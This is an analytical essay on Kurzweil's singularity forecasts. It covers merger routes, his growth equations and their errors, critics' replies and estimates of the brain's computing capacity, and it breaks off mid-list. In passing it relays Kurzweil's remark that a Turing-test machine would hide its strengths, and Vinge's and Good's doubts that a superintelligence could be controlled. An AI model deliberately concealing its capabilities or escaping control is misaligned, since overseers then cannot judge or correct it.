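# Merging humans with machines, and whether machine intelligence will outpace biological intelligence

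## What the claim says and where it came from

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognizing speech, has argued since the late 1990s that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence, and that people will keep up by merging with it. He uses "nonbiological intelligence" to mean intelligence that runs on machines, either in a separate computer or in a device joined to a brain. Biological intelligence is the thinking of living brains without such devices. He expects the merged intelligence to exceed today's by so much around 2045 that human life will change beyond recognition, and he calls that period the Singularity.

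Kurzweil (2002) made the argument in *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk to a group of scientists. He said that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), a figure that people might dispute but that is "for all practical purposes, fixed". Machines at the time performed millions of times fewer, but their capacity was growing exponentially, multiplying by at least the same factor in each equal period, and he expected it to pass the total for brains in the 2020s. The crossover is the date when the two totals are equal. After that, he said, the gap would keep widening until perhaps one trillionth of intelligence was biological.

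The argument contains four claims:

1. The capacity of machines doubles about every year.
2. The capacity of biological brains does not grow.
3. Machines will therefore come to hold most of the intelligence on Earth.
4. People will merge with the machines, and so remain part of the leading intelligence.

Kurzweil bases the yearly doubling on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design, so progress accelerates. He usually plots price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. In his *Scientific American* article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. In his book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months.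 Price-performance differs from total capacity, which also depends on how much the world spends on chips.

Kurzweil treats biological intelligence as constant because evolution is slow and the brain's design is old. By the estimate in his 2024 book, our ancestors gained roughly one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years. In the magazine essay *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) put one brain at 10^16 calculations per second and added that even genetic engineering would not appreciably change the figure. He thinks machines will lead through their ability to share knowledge as well as their speed. A computer can pass what it has learned to any number of others, whereas a person who learns French cannot copy it into a friend's head.

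### Why the claims can come apart

Kurzweil tends to state all this in one breath, but each claim could be true while the next is false.

Biological capacity could also grow while machine capacity doubled every year. The human population might rise, or biologists might find ways to improve the intellect itself, which *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. (Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and much of this debate's vocabulary comes from him.) Such growth would do little to weaken Kurzweil's conclusion, because even a doubling of all human brainpower would delay the crossover by only one year if machine capacity doubles every year.

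The argument depends more on the step from capacity to intelligence. If brains stay the same and machine capacity keeps doubling for long enough, machines must eventually perform more calculations per second than brains do, but they will not necessarily have more intelligence. A warehouse of fast computers may have very little intelligence without the right software. Kurzweil recognizes this. In 2002 he claimed predominance only "from a hardware perspective", and in the Scientific American article he called processing power necessary but not sufficient. He expects engineers to find the missing software largely by working out how the brain works and copying it, which is a forecast about neuroscience that no chart of computing prices can support. The doubling might also stop too early. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority suspected that single neurons compute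 far more than most people assume, enough to leave the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. If so, he thought, hardware progress might level off before anything "woke up".

Finally, machines could predominate without people merging with them. The prediction that people will merge doesn't follow from a count of calculations. It depends partly on surgery and engineering and partly on what people will want. The word "so" in the last claim also rests on an unstated prediction that a person who merges will stay in the lead. That is open to question if only a trillionth of intelligence is biological, because the person might no longer be in control.

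In the 2006 essay, Kurzweil replies that nonbiological intelligence should still count as human because it derives entirely from human-machine civilization and will draw, at least in part, on a human-made version of the brain. This reply is too broad, because it applies equally well to a computer with no link to any living person. If such a computer counts as human, humanity keeps the lead even if machines far surpass every living person, whether or not anyone merges with them. For the claim about merging to be falsifiable, it has to concern particular people and how their thinking joins with a machine's.

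### Four forms of merger

A merger is any joining of human and machine thinking close enough that someone could claim the two are one mind. People have used the word to mean at least four different things.

The mildest form is the use of tools outside the body, such as a phone. All information from the phone reaches its owner through the eyes and ears, and the owner responds with the fingers or voice. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil treated the phone as an early and rather slow version of what is coming, since people already think with it and would prefer the thoughts to appear without typing.

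A brain-computer interface (BCI) bypasses the senses and muscles by recording signals from the brain, or sending signals into it, to connect it with a computer. Kurzweil's 2008 examples of devices linked to the brain include the cochlear implant, which restores hearing, and a chip that a team at Emory University put into the brain of a paralyzed stroke patient, who could then move a cursor by thought. In 2006 he had forecast a far more extensive device, made up of billions of nanobots (robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream) that would supplement the brain's 100 trillion slow connections with fast virtual ones. By 2024 he was writing about layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, in distant data centres.

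These examples restore something that a patient has lost. Vinge already saw that adding something nobody has ever had, as the forecast requires, is much harder. He wrote that a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients and that tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second, but he judged a fast channel *in addition* to the brain's existing paths "vastly more intractable".

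In gradual replacement, the device takes over work that brain tissue used to do. Kurzweil described a retinal implant, then under development, as replacing some of the circuits that process vision. He also pointed to Theodore Berger's group at the University of Southern California, which had built chips that match the behaviour of substantial clusters of neurons. A patient who receives one such part is clearly still the same person. But if the operation is repeated often enough, no original tissue remains, even though no single step exchanged a brain for a computer.

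Uploading means copying a mind to a computer. In the Scientific American version, technicians slice a frozen brain very thinly, record every neuron and connection, and rebuild them in a machine. A later method would send nanobots through the capillaries to scan a living brain from within. In his 2006 essay, Ray Kurzweil writes of people "backing ourselves up" and so gaining a virtual immortality. But he also points out that if the scan leaves the original unharmed, the new Ray will remember growing up in Queens and insist that the procedure worked, while the old Ray is still in his old brain. Copying a person this way may not count as merging them with a machine.

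Evidence for one of these forms is therefore poor evidence for another. Nearly everybody carries a phone, which shows that people will adopt a useful tool. But this is little evidence about how many would accept an operation, and no evidence about whether a copy of a person would be that person.

### From symbiosis to Singularity

The idea that people and machines could work together so closely that they form a new kind of thinker is older than the idea of the Singularity. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) modelled this partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to reproduce and feed. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures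 into comparable form. Computers could do this work far better, so he hoped to see brains and machines "coupled together very tightly", with people setting the goals, framing the hypotheses and judging the results, and machines doing the routine work. He planned to couple them through better displays, languages and shared computers, which are all tools outside the body.

Licklider also conceded, mainly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts, that machines alone would one day do most of the thinking. He expected the symbiosis of humans and machines to last only until then. An Air Force study had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which left perhaps fifteen years for the partnership, though he added that it could be ten or 500. Kurzweil, by contrast, makes the partnership permanent, and this is the part of his view that most needs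 an argument.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician I. J. Good explained why the interim might end abruptly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided (in the passage as Vinge quotes it) that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's argument does not involve humans merging with machines. It also requires one machine that is better than its designers, whereas Kurzweil's requires only that a long trend in computing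 continue.

Vinge and Kurzweil both took the comparison of hardware with brains from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and author of *Mind Children* (1988). Vinge cites the book on the steady improvement of computers, and says that most people at the 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Kurzweil credits Moravec with the point that a body built from DNA, however well people tune it, will remain a "second-class robot" compared with what engineers could build.

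In 1993 Vinge combined these ideas and called the outcome the "singularity". (The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but apparently meant ordinary technical progress.) Vinge saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do so together with its users, the link between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the human era to end shortly after it did.

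Vinge called joining people to computers "intelligence amplification." He thought it was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. But he did not think it was obviously safer. Amplified people might form a sinister elite, and they would keep the competitive instincts that humans evolved through fighting, which a mind built from scratch might lack.

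Vinge's superhuman intelligence may be a machine, which would make it a separate being from us. He compares its relation to us with ours to rabbits and chimpanzees, and he doubts that anyone can confine it or bind it by rules. The best outcome he can imagine is that humans become their own successors, but even that makes him uneasy, because a mind that has grown without limit may have little sympathy for the person it once was. Kurzweil expects this outcome, through a civilization in which humans and machines merge. He agrees with Vinge that nobody could control a superintelligence, but in the 2024 book he says AI will be an extension of ourselves rather than a competitor. He therefore relies on the merger for much of the safety that others seek through control. Vinge sees the singularity as a point past which our models fail, while Kurzweil uses the word as a metaphor for a change too great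 to grasp with present minds, and trusts that people will enhance those minds fast enough to adapt.

### The current timetable

Kurzweil published his date for human-level AI in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and his date for the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in 2024 he kept both. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass a strict Turing test, meaning that judges who converse by text with the machine and with people will be unable to tell which is which. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers harder than most. He says that a machine at that level would have to hide its strengths, since instant answers to every mathematical problem would give it away, and that it would already exceed the best humans in most fields. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that he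 expects systems that resemble human-level AI before 2029, but not ones that convince people as early as 2026.

That date concerns machines alone, and an AI could meet it without anyone having merged with a machine. Kurzweil expects the merger in the 2030s, when people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain, which he says produces abstract thought) to computers in the cloud. He says the nonbiological portion of a connected mind will by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological portion, and that the expansion will be many millions-fold by 2045. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes ten more doublings. If people keep spending the same amount on the nonbiological portion, that would take ten years at one doubling a year, or a little over thirteen at one every sixteen months, the rate he now gives for price-performance.

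## Kurzweil's calculation and its critics

Kurzweil set out the theory behind the yearly doubling, with equations, in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He applies the law to biological evolution as well as technology. The first steps of life took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and Homo sapiens took only hundreds of thousands. Technology continues the process faster. As a technology gets cheaper, people invest more in it, which speeds its progress further. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to another and the overall growth continues.

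Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. It begins with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors to integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth would form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but these points curve upward because the doubling time was getting shorter. Kurzweil built a small model to explain this acceleration.

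### The equations of 2001

Kurzweil works with two quantities: V, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates in proportion to speed, because designers work with the computers they already have, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give

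dW/dt = abW

and the solution is W = W₀e^(abt), ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. (W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Kurzweil leaves it out, but without it the model would begin with no knowledge and never acquire any.)

To get the upward curve he adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially: N = e^(gt). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, N times V. Writing k for the constants,

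dW/dt = kNW = ke^(gt)W

Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left and ke^(gt) on the right, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential with another exponential as its exponent. Since V is proportional to W, it has the same form.

Kurzweil prints a different solution, which in his notation is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression reduces to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises linearly, much more slowly than he claims. The error has a limited effect because the equation he started from does have a double exponential as its solution, and the formula he later fits to his data is also a double exponential.

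His assumptions matter more. Kurzweil calls V = aW conservative, since separate inventions tend to multiply one another's effect. But the model also assumes that a unit of computing yields the same amount of new knowledge regardless of how much people already know. If the easy discoveries come first instead, so that dW/dt = kNW^p with p even slightly below 1, then in the long run W grows as e^(gt/(1−p)). This is an exponential with a fixed doubling time, because the extra spending only makes up for the extra difficulty. If spending also stops growing, knowledge increases only as a power of time. The shrinking doubling time is therefore the most fragile part of the law, and the dates Kurzweil takes from the model depend on it.

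### From the curve to the calendar

The formula that Kurzweil fits to the twentieth-century machines is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table gives its values for several years, with the doubling time that the slope of the curve implies for each.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 49 months |
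| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14.5 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 10.9 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7.9 months |

Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a doubling time of sixteen months, which is longer than the formula implies even for 2000. If that is the current pace, the doubling time has stopped shrinking.

Kurzweil estimates that a brain has about 10^11 neurons, that each neuron has an average of 10^3 connections, and that each connection performs about 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, a generous estimate of the human population, would perform 2 × 10^26. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. From 2000 onward, however, Kurzweil counts the simple operations at the connections of an artificial neural network, which he assumes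 cost at least 100 times less than ordinary calculations. By his own conversion, this difference is equivalent to about six years of progress.

The crossover depends on the combined computing capacity of all the world's machines, so none of these dates marks it. If human brains had a million times the capacity of machines when Kurzweil gave his 2002 talk, machines would have needed twenty doublings to catch up, since 2^20 is just over a million. At one doubling a year, they would have caught up in 2022. If the gap had been ten million times, they would have needed three or four more years.

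Kurzweil worries little about his brain figure because a thousandfold error in it changes the number of doublings needed by only ten. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling. If each doubling takes sixteen months, the same twenty doublings take nearly 27 years and put the crossover around 2029.

### The route to 2045

A double exponential gets very steep, but it is finite at every date and has no special point. Kurzweil accepts this. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticized his use of exponential growth, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see, and not to a point of infinity. The date of the Singularity therefore depends on a threshold he chooses.

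In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world was spending over $10^11 a year on computation and would be spending $10^12 by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each. Together these would provide 10^26 calculations per second, his figure for all living human brains. (With specialized chips and spare capacity on the internet, he thought the yearly total might reach 10^29.) He did not regard this as the Singularity, because it did not yet amount to a profound expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, however, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second. He set the date of the Singularity at 2045 because a year's production would then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

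AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, sets out the argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and finds several gaps. Kurzweil wants to compare the total capacity of machines with that of brains, but he calculates only the machine capacity produced in a year. AI Impacts thinks total capacity and annual production are probably similar in practice, and simple arithmetic supports this. If production doubles every year and old machines stay in use, the machines from all earlier years together have about as much capacity as those made in the current year. The total is then about twice annual production, so it reaches any given level about a year earlier.

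The threshold is harder to defend. AI Impacts points out that a billionfold excess might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened. But Kurzweil gives no reason why machines equal to all of humanity in the early 2030s would leave life much as it was, or why a thousandfold excess would not be enough.

The speed of the increase is also a problem. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, which at one a year would last from the early 2030s to the early 2060s. To finish by 2045, price-performance would have to double about every five months, and Kurzweil's fitted curve is not that steep in those years. If he starts from his higher figure of 10^29, the remaining millionfold increase takes twenty doublings at about eight months each, which is close to the curve. But then machines would already have exceeded all human brains a thousandfold by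 the early 2030s, and it is even less clear why the Singularity would not come until 2045. Spending cannot explain the acceleration either, because he keeps it at $10^12 a year throughout, although growing expenditure produced the double exponential in his model. He makes a similar error in his interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), where he says that information technology doubles its power every year and will gain a factor of a billion in 25 years, although 25 yearly doublings give a factor of about 34 million.

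The intermediate dates also moved between 2002 and 2005. In the 2002 talk the crossover came in the 2020s, but in the 2005 book production matches human brains only in the early 2030s. The difference between production and total stock accounts for about one year of that delay. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil had expected $1,000 of computing in 2030 to match around a thousand brains. The main estimate in the 2005 book is 10^17, or ten brains at the 10^16 he was by then using for each. Yet the year in which $1,000 would buy the capacity of all humanity became earlier, moving from about 2049 to the mid-2040s. The 2005 forecast is therefore lower than the earlier one around 2030 but higher by the mid-2040s, which requires faster growth over the roughly thirteen years in between.

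### Whether the growth levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts for businesses, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the beginning of an S-curve for an exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he starts from the logistic equation, which biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains, and the solution is

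X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Long before t₀ this is almost exactly an exponential. By the time the quantity has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the two curves differ by 15 per cent, and Modis thinks that nobody could then confuse them.

In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of the book, Kurzweil claims that information technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. To estimate how much growth remains, Modis looks for the knee in three processes that once seemed exponential. He finds it at about 7 per cent of the ceiling for American oil production, 8 per cent for world population and 12.5 per cent for the number of transistors on an Intel processor. From its knee, a process can therefore grow at most fourteenfold,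 which is far too little for a Singularity.

Kurzweil agrees about the S-curves. In his 2001 essay he predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. But he argues that when one method is exhausted, another takes over, as had already happened at least four times, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be next. He thinks the limits of computing in general are far away. In his 2005 book he uses the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimates of what matter can compute to argue that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform between 10^42 and 10^50 calculations per second.

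Modis answers that a series of small S-curves can itself follow a large one. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries and then had hardly any left to find. He also doubts that people will keep wanting more speed, since drivers no longer ask for faster cars or shoppers for thinner pocket calculators.

The second of these is the better point, because the model depends on people continuing to spend. The estimate from the knee is weak. Modis himself observes that an exponential has no knee: on a logarithmic plot it is a straight line, and on an ordinary one the apparent bend moves when the scale changes. He therefore redefines the knee as the point when a process begins to affect society seriously. He then argues that nothing below a tenth of its final size can do so, comparing it to a seedling that any rabbit might eat. Even if that holds for trees,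 applying it to computing assumes that the ceiling is near, which is what he set out to prove. He also can't determine the ceiling from the early data, where the exponential and the S-curve coincide. When he fits an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, uncertain by up to 75 per cent. When he uses only the years since 1900, the curve flattens out within this century at a tiny fraction of that.

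So Modis has not shown that the growth must stop before 2045. Kurzweil has shown that physics leaves room for more growth, but not that engineers will find a new method each time they need one.

### Whether Kurzweil chose his examples

The law of accelerating returns covers technology in general, where there is often no price or speed to plot, so Kurzweil counts milestones instead. He concludes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. In *The Six Epochs*, he calculates that there will therefore be about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of progress in the year 2000.

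Much of the evidence came from Modis, who had collected 302 milestones from several authors' timelines, beginning with the Big Bang, and grouped them into 28 clusters. Modis acknowledges that one timeline came without dates, so he added them himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third began as an assignment a biology professor posted for his class. He also assumes that all the milestones are equally important and defines the change each one brings as its importance divided by the time until the next. The steep rise in "change" on his graph therefore reflects only the shortening gaps between milestones.

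Those gaps might shorten because people remember recent events better. Modis raises this possibility after someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil admitted that the rate of such shifts is hard to measure, but held that people can dispute the details of his charts and still get the same powerful trends. That is a fair answer to disputes over single entries, but it doesn't address a bias that every compiler shares, because combining their lists preserves it.

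An exponential fitted to the milestones made the testable but extreme prediction that by 2022 a new milestone would appear every six days. In a later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none appeared. His S-curve predicts the next one around 2033. The result counts against the exponential, although Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone.

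*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* is sympathetic overall but makes a similar complaint about the technologies on Kurzweil's charts, accusing him of cherry-picking. Readers supplied the missing cases in the comments. The fastest passenger and military aircraft, Concorde and the Blackbird, both dated from about forty years earlier and had gone out of service. Drug discovery and construction costs had not followed the law either. Other readers defended him, pointing out that many technologies do improve by a percentage each year, which is slow exponential growth, and that the price of solar panels had been halving about once a decade. But one reader noticed that when Kurzweil discussed solar power, he switched from the power a dollar buys to the total amount installed, which can grow quickly for years just because people buy more.

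These examples weaken the case for a law about all technology. They weaken the forecast for computing less, because there Kurzweil plots the computing speed that a fixed sum buys across a century of machines.

### Hardware, software and the brain

Kurzweil accepts that fast hardware is not enough, so his prediction depends on the software being ready at the same time. But in the 2002 talk he acknowledged that software was improving with a much longer doubling time. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that the software would not be ready in time.

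AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes Allen and Greaves's case that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought science would have to accelerate massively to gain the necessary understanding by 2045. They expected progress to slow instead, which in Kurzweil's model means that p is below 1 for neuroscience, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that understanding the brain's neural structure is "getting harder as we learn more", since each closer look reveals more variation.

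Kurzweil answered within about a week. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011) he complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, and had cited only the 2001 essay. He accused Allen of ignoring his arguments, including a long chapter on reverse engineering the brain. One of these arguments concerns the genome, which is about 800 million bytes. Kurzweil estimates that compression reduces it to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word, and that only slightly more than half of that describes the brain. He concludes that the brain's design must contain a great deal of repetition. For example, the cerebellum holds more than half the brain's neurons, but the genome describes its basic wiring once and growth repeats it billions of times.

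Kurzweil also lists models of brain regions that already worked. Researchers at the University of Texas simulated a piece of cerebellum with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections. They tested it on a classic experiment where a person hears a tone along with a puff of air to the eye, and after 100 or 200 trials blinks at the tone alone. Once they had tuned its parameters, the simulation learned and unlearned the response much as people and animals do, and when they removed parts of the network, it failed in the same ways as rabbits with lesions. Lloyd Watts built a model of the brain's auditory regions that could pick out one voice from background noise.

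These successes come from parts of the brain close to the senses and muscles, where experimenters can measure inputs and outputs. They tell us little about how long it will take to understand reasoning. The genome argument is also weaker than it looks. A commenter on the review compares DNA to a program written in an extremely complex language, the human body, and run on a lifetime of experience. A short program can be very hard to understand, particularly for someone still learning the language.

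In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil called it "rather conservative" to expect a model of how the brain works within 25 years, and in the 2005 book he reports that the resolution of brain scans and the size of databases double about every year. But AI Impacts points out that the book's argument does not measure software progress in years or compare it with hardware progress, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. The complexity brake could also apply even if data grows this fast, since scientists may need ever more data for each new insight.

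Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, tried to avoid the problem by arguing that people can scan a system and simulate it without understanding it. This duplication route probably needs less theory than Allen and Greaves supposed, but it still needs some, because whoever makes the scan has to know which details to record. Kurzweil's own estimates of the computation required vary a thousandfold with the level of detail. In the 2005 book, he estimates that simulating what the brain's regions do would take 10^16 calculations per second, and that including the fine structure inside each neuron would take 10^19.

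The remaining route, building something from scratch, deserved more attention than it received in the exchange. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil had suggested training neural networks to read and then having them read all the world's literature. The language models of the 2020s were developed in roughly this way, by training on enormous amounts of text, while neuroscientists were still far from a complete account of the brain. To that extent, Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience but overestimated how much depended on it. But the same development also weakens Kurzweil's calculation. The brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second is a sensible estimate of the capacity needed by a machine that copies the brain, but a machine that works differently may need far more or far less.

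## Measurements of human brain capacity, and whether it is fixed

Kurzweil's figure of about 10^16 operations per second for one brain is hard to check, because a brain doesn't do arithmetic on stored numbers as a computer does. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt to put bounds on the figure. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might do the work that people do. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, mainly in neuroscience, computing and physics.

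Carlsmith asks how many operations per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. This is a different question from how many operations a brain performs, or the minimum a computer would need. He compares it to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer might work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, but a better design might need fewer.

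### Four ways to estimate

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which starts from the signals that neurons send one another. A neuron fires brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which travel to its synapses, the connections with other neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each arriving spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Modelling what determines whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second per neuron, which also totals 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

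Brains also signal through diffusing chemicals, electric fields and glia, non-neuronal cells long thought to do mostly maintenance. Carlsmith accepts that some of these matter, but doubts they would add much to the total computation. For example, glia are about as numerous as neurons, so allotting each one as much computation as a neuron would only about double the total.

The functional method estimates the computation needed to match a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Scaling up from neural networks that predict its output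 more closely gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain, so estimates based on the retina differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

Carlsmith also makes an estimate based on the visual cortex. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories needs about 10^9 operations per image. A person can recognize ten images a second, and at that rate the network would need about 10^10 operations a second. To scale this up, Carlsmith relies on what he calls "very made-up" guesses about how much of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more computing the network would need to do it as well as a person.

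The limit method uses a result from physics, Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation works on 8-bit numbers and erases eight bits, the brain can perform at most about 10^21 operations per second. This would be a strict limit only if the brain worked like a digital computer. In principle a system can compute while erasing very few bits, although two of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected the brain to erase many.

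The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts measured the brain in the same units as a standard test of supercomputers, then converted the result to operations per second using the typical ratio between the two. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single V100 chip and got a much lower figure. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

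| Method | Starting point | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes, synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, retina | Edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, retina | Neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, visual cortex | Image classification | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | At most about 10^21 |
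| Communication | Supercomputer ratios (AI Impacts) | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication | One V100 chip (Christiano) | 10^14 or less |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it would need more than 10^21. He warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

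Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 is well within the mechanistic range. Using 10^15 instead would make the crossover a little over four doublings earlier, and using 10^21 would make it almost sixteen doublings later. This uncertainty is larger than the thousandfold error Kurzweil allowed for.

### Why the estimates disagree

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS, an even wider range. The highest is based on treating protein units in microtubules, the tiny tubes that stiffen a cell, as bits that switch within nanoseconds. The engineer Eric Drexler compared AI systems performing narrow tasks with the brain performing similar ones, and concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOPS.

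Most of the disagreement comes from not knowing which biological details affect what a brain can do. Researchers can't record all the inputs to a neuron in a living animal, so they can't say for certain which simple model would reproduce its output. Better instruments might not be enough. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and manipulate every part of it and found interesting patterns, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processed information.

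Because there is so little evidence, experts' estimates depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for proof that anything can be left out. Neither side can offer much proof, and their estimates differ widely.

More recent work has not settled the matter, and some of it borrows Carlsmith's answer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and puts the range in the literature at 10^15 to 10^17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which presents a design for brain-like hardware,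 gives figures between about 9 × 10^16 and 6 × 10^18. Several of the papers that use 10^15 rely on Carlsmith's report, so the number's popularity is weak evidence for it.

### Matching a brain and copying one

A machine can do what a brain does without working the same way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the right outputs by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the original. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

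Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They list eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants thought that a successful emulation would need one of three levels in the middle:

- A spiking neural network, which tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each synapse, would take 10^18 operations per second.
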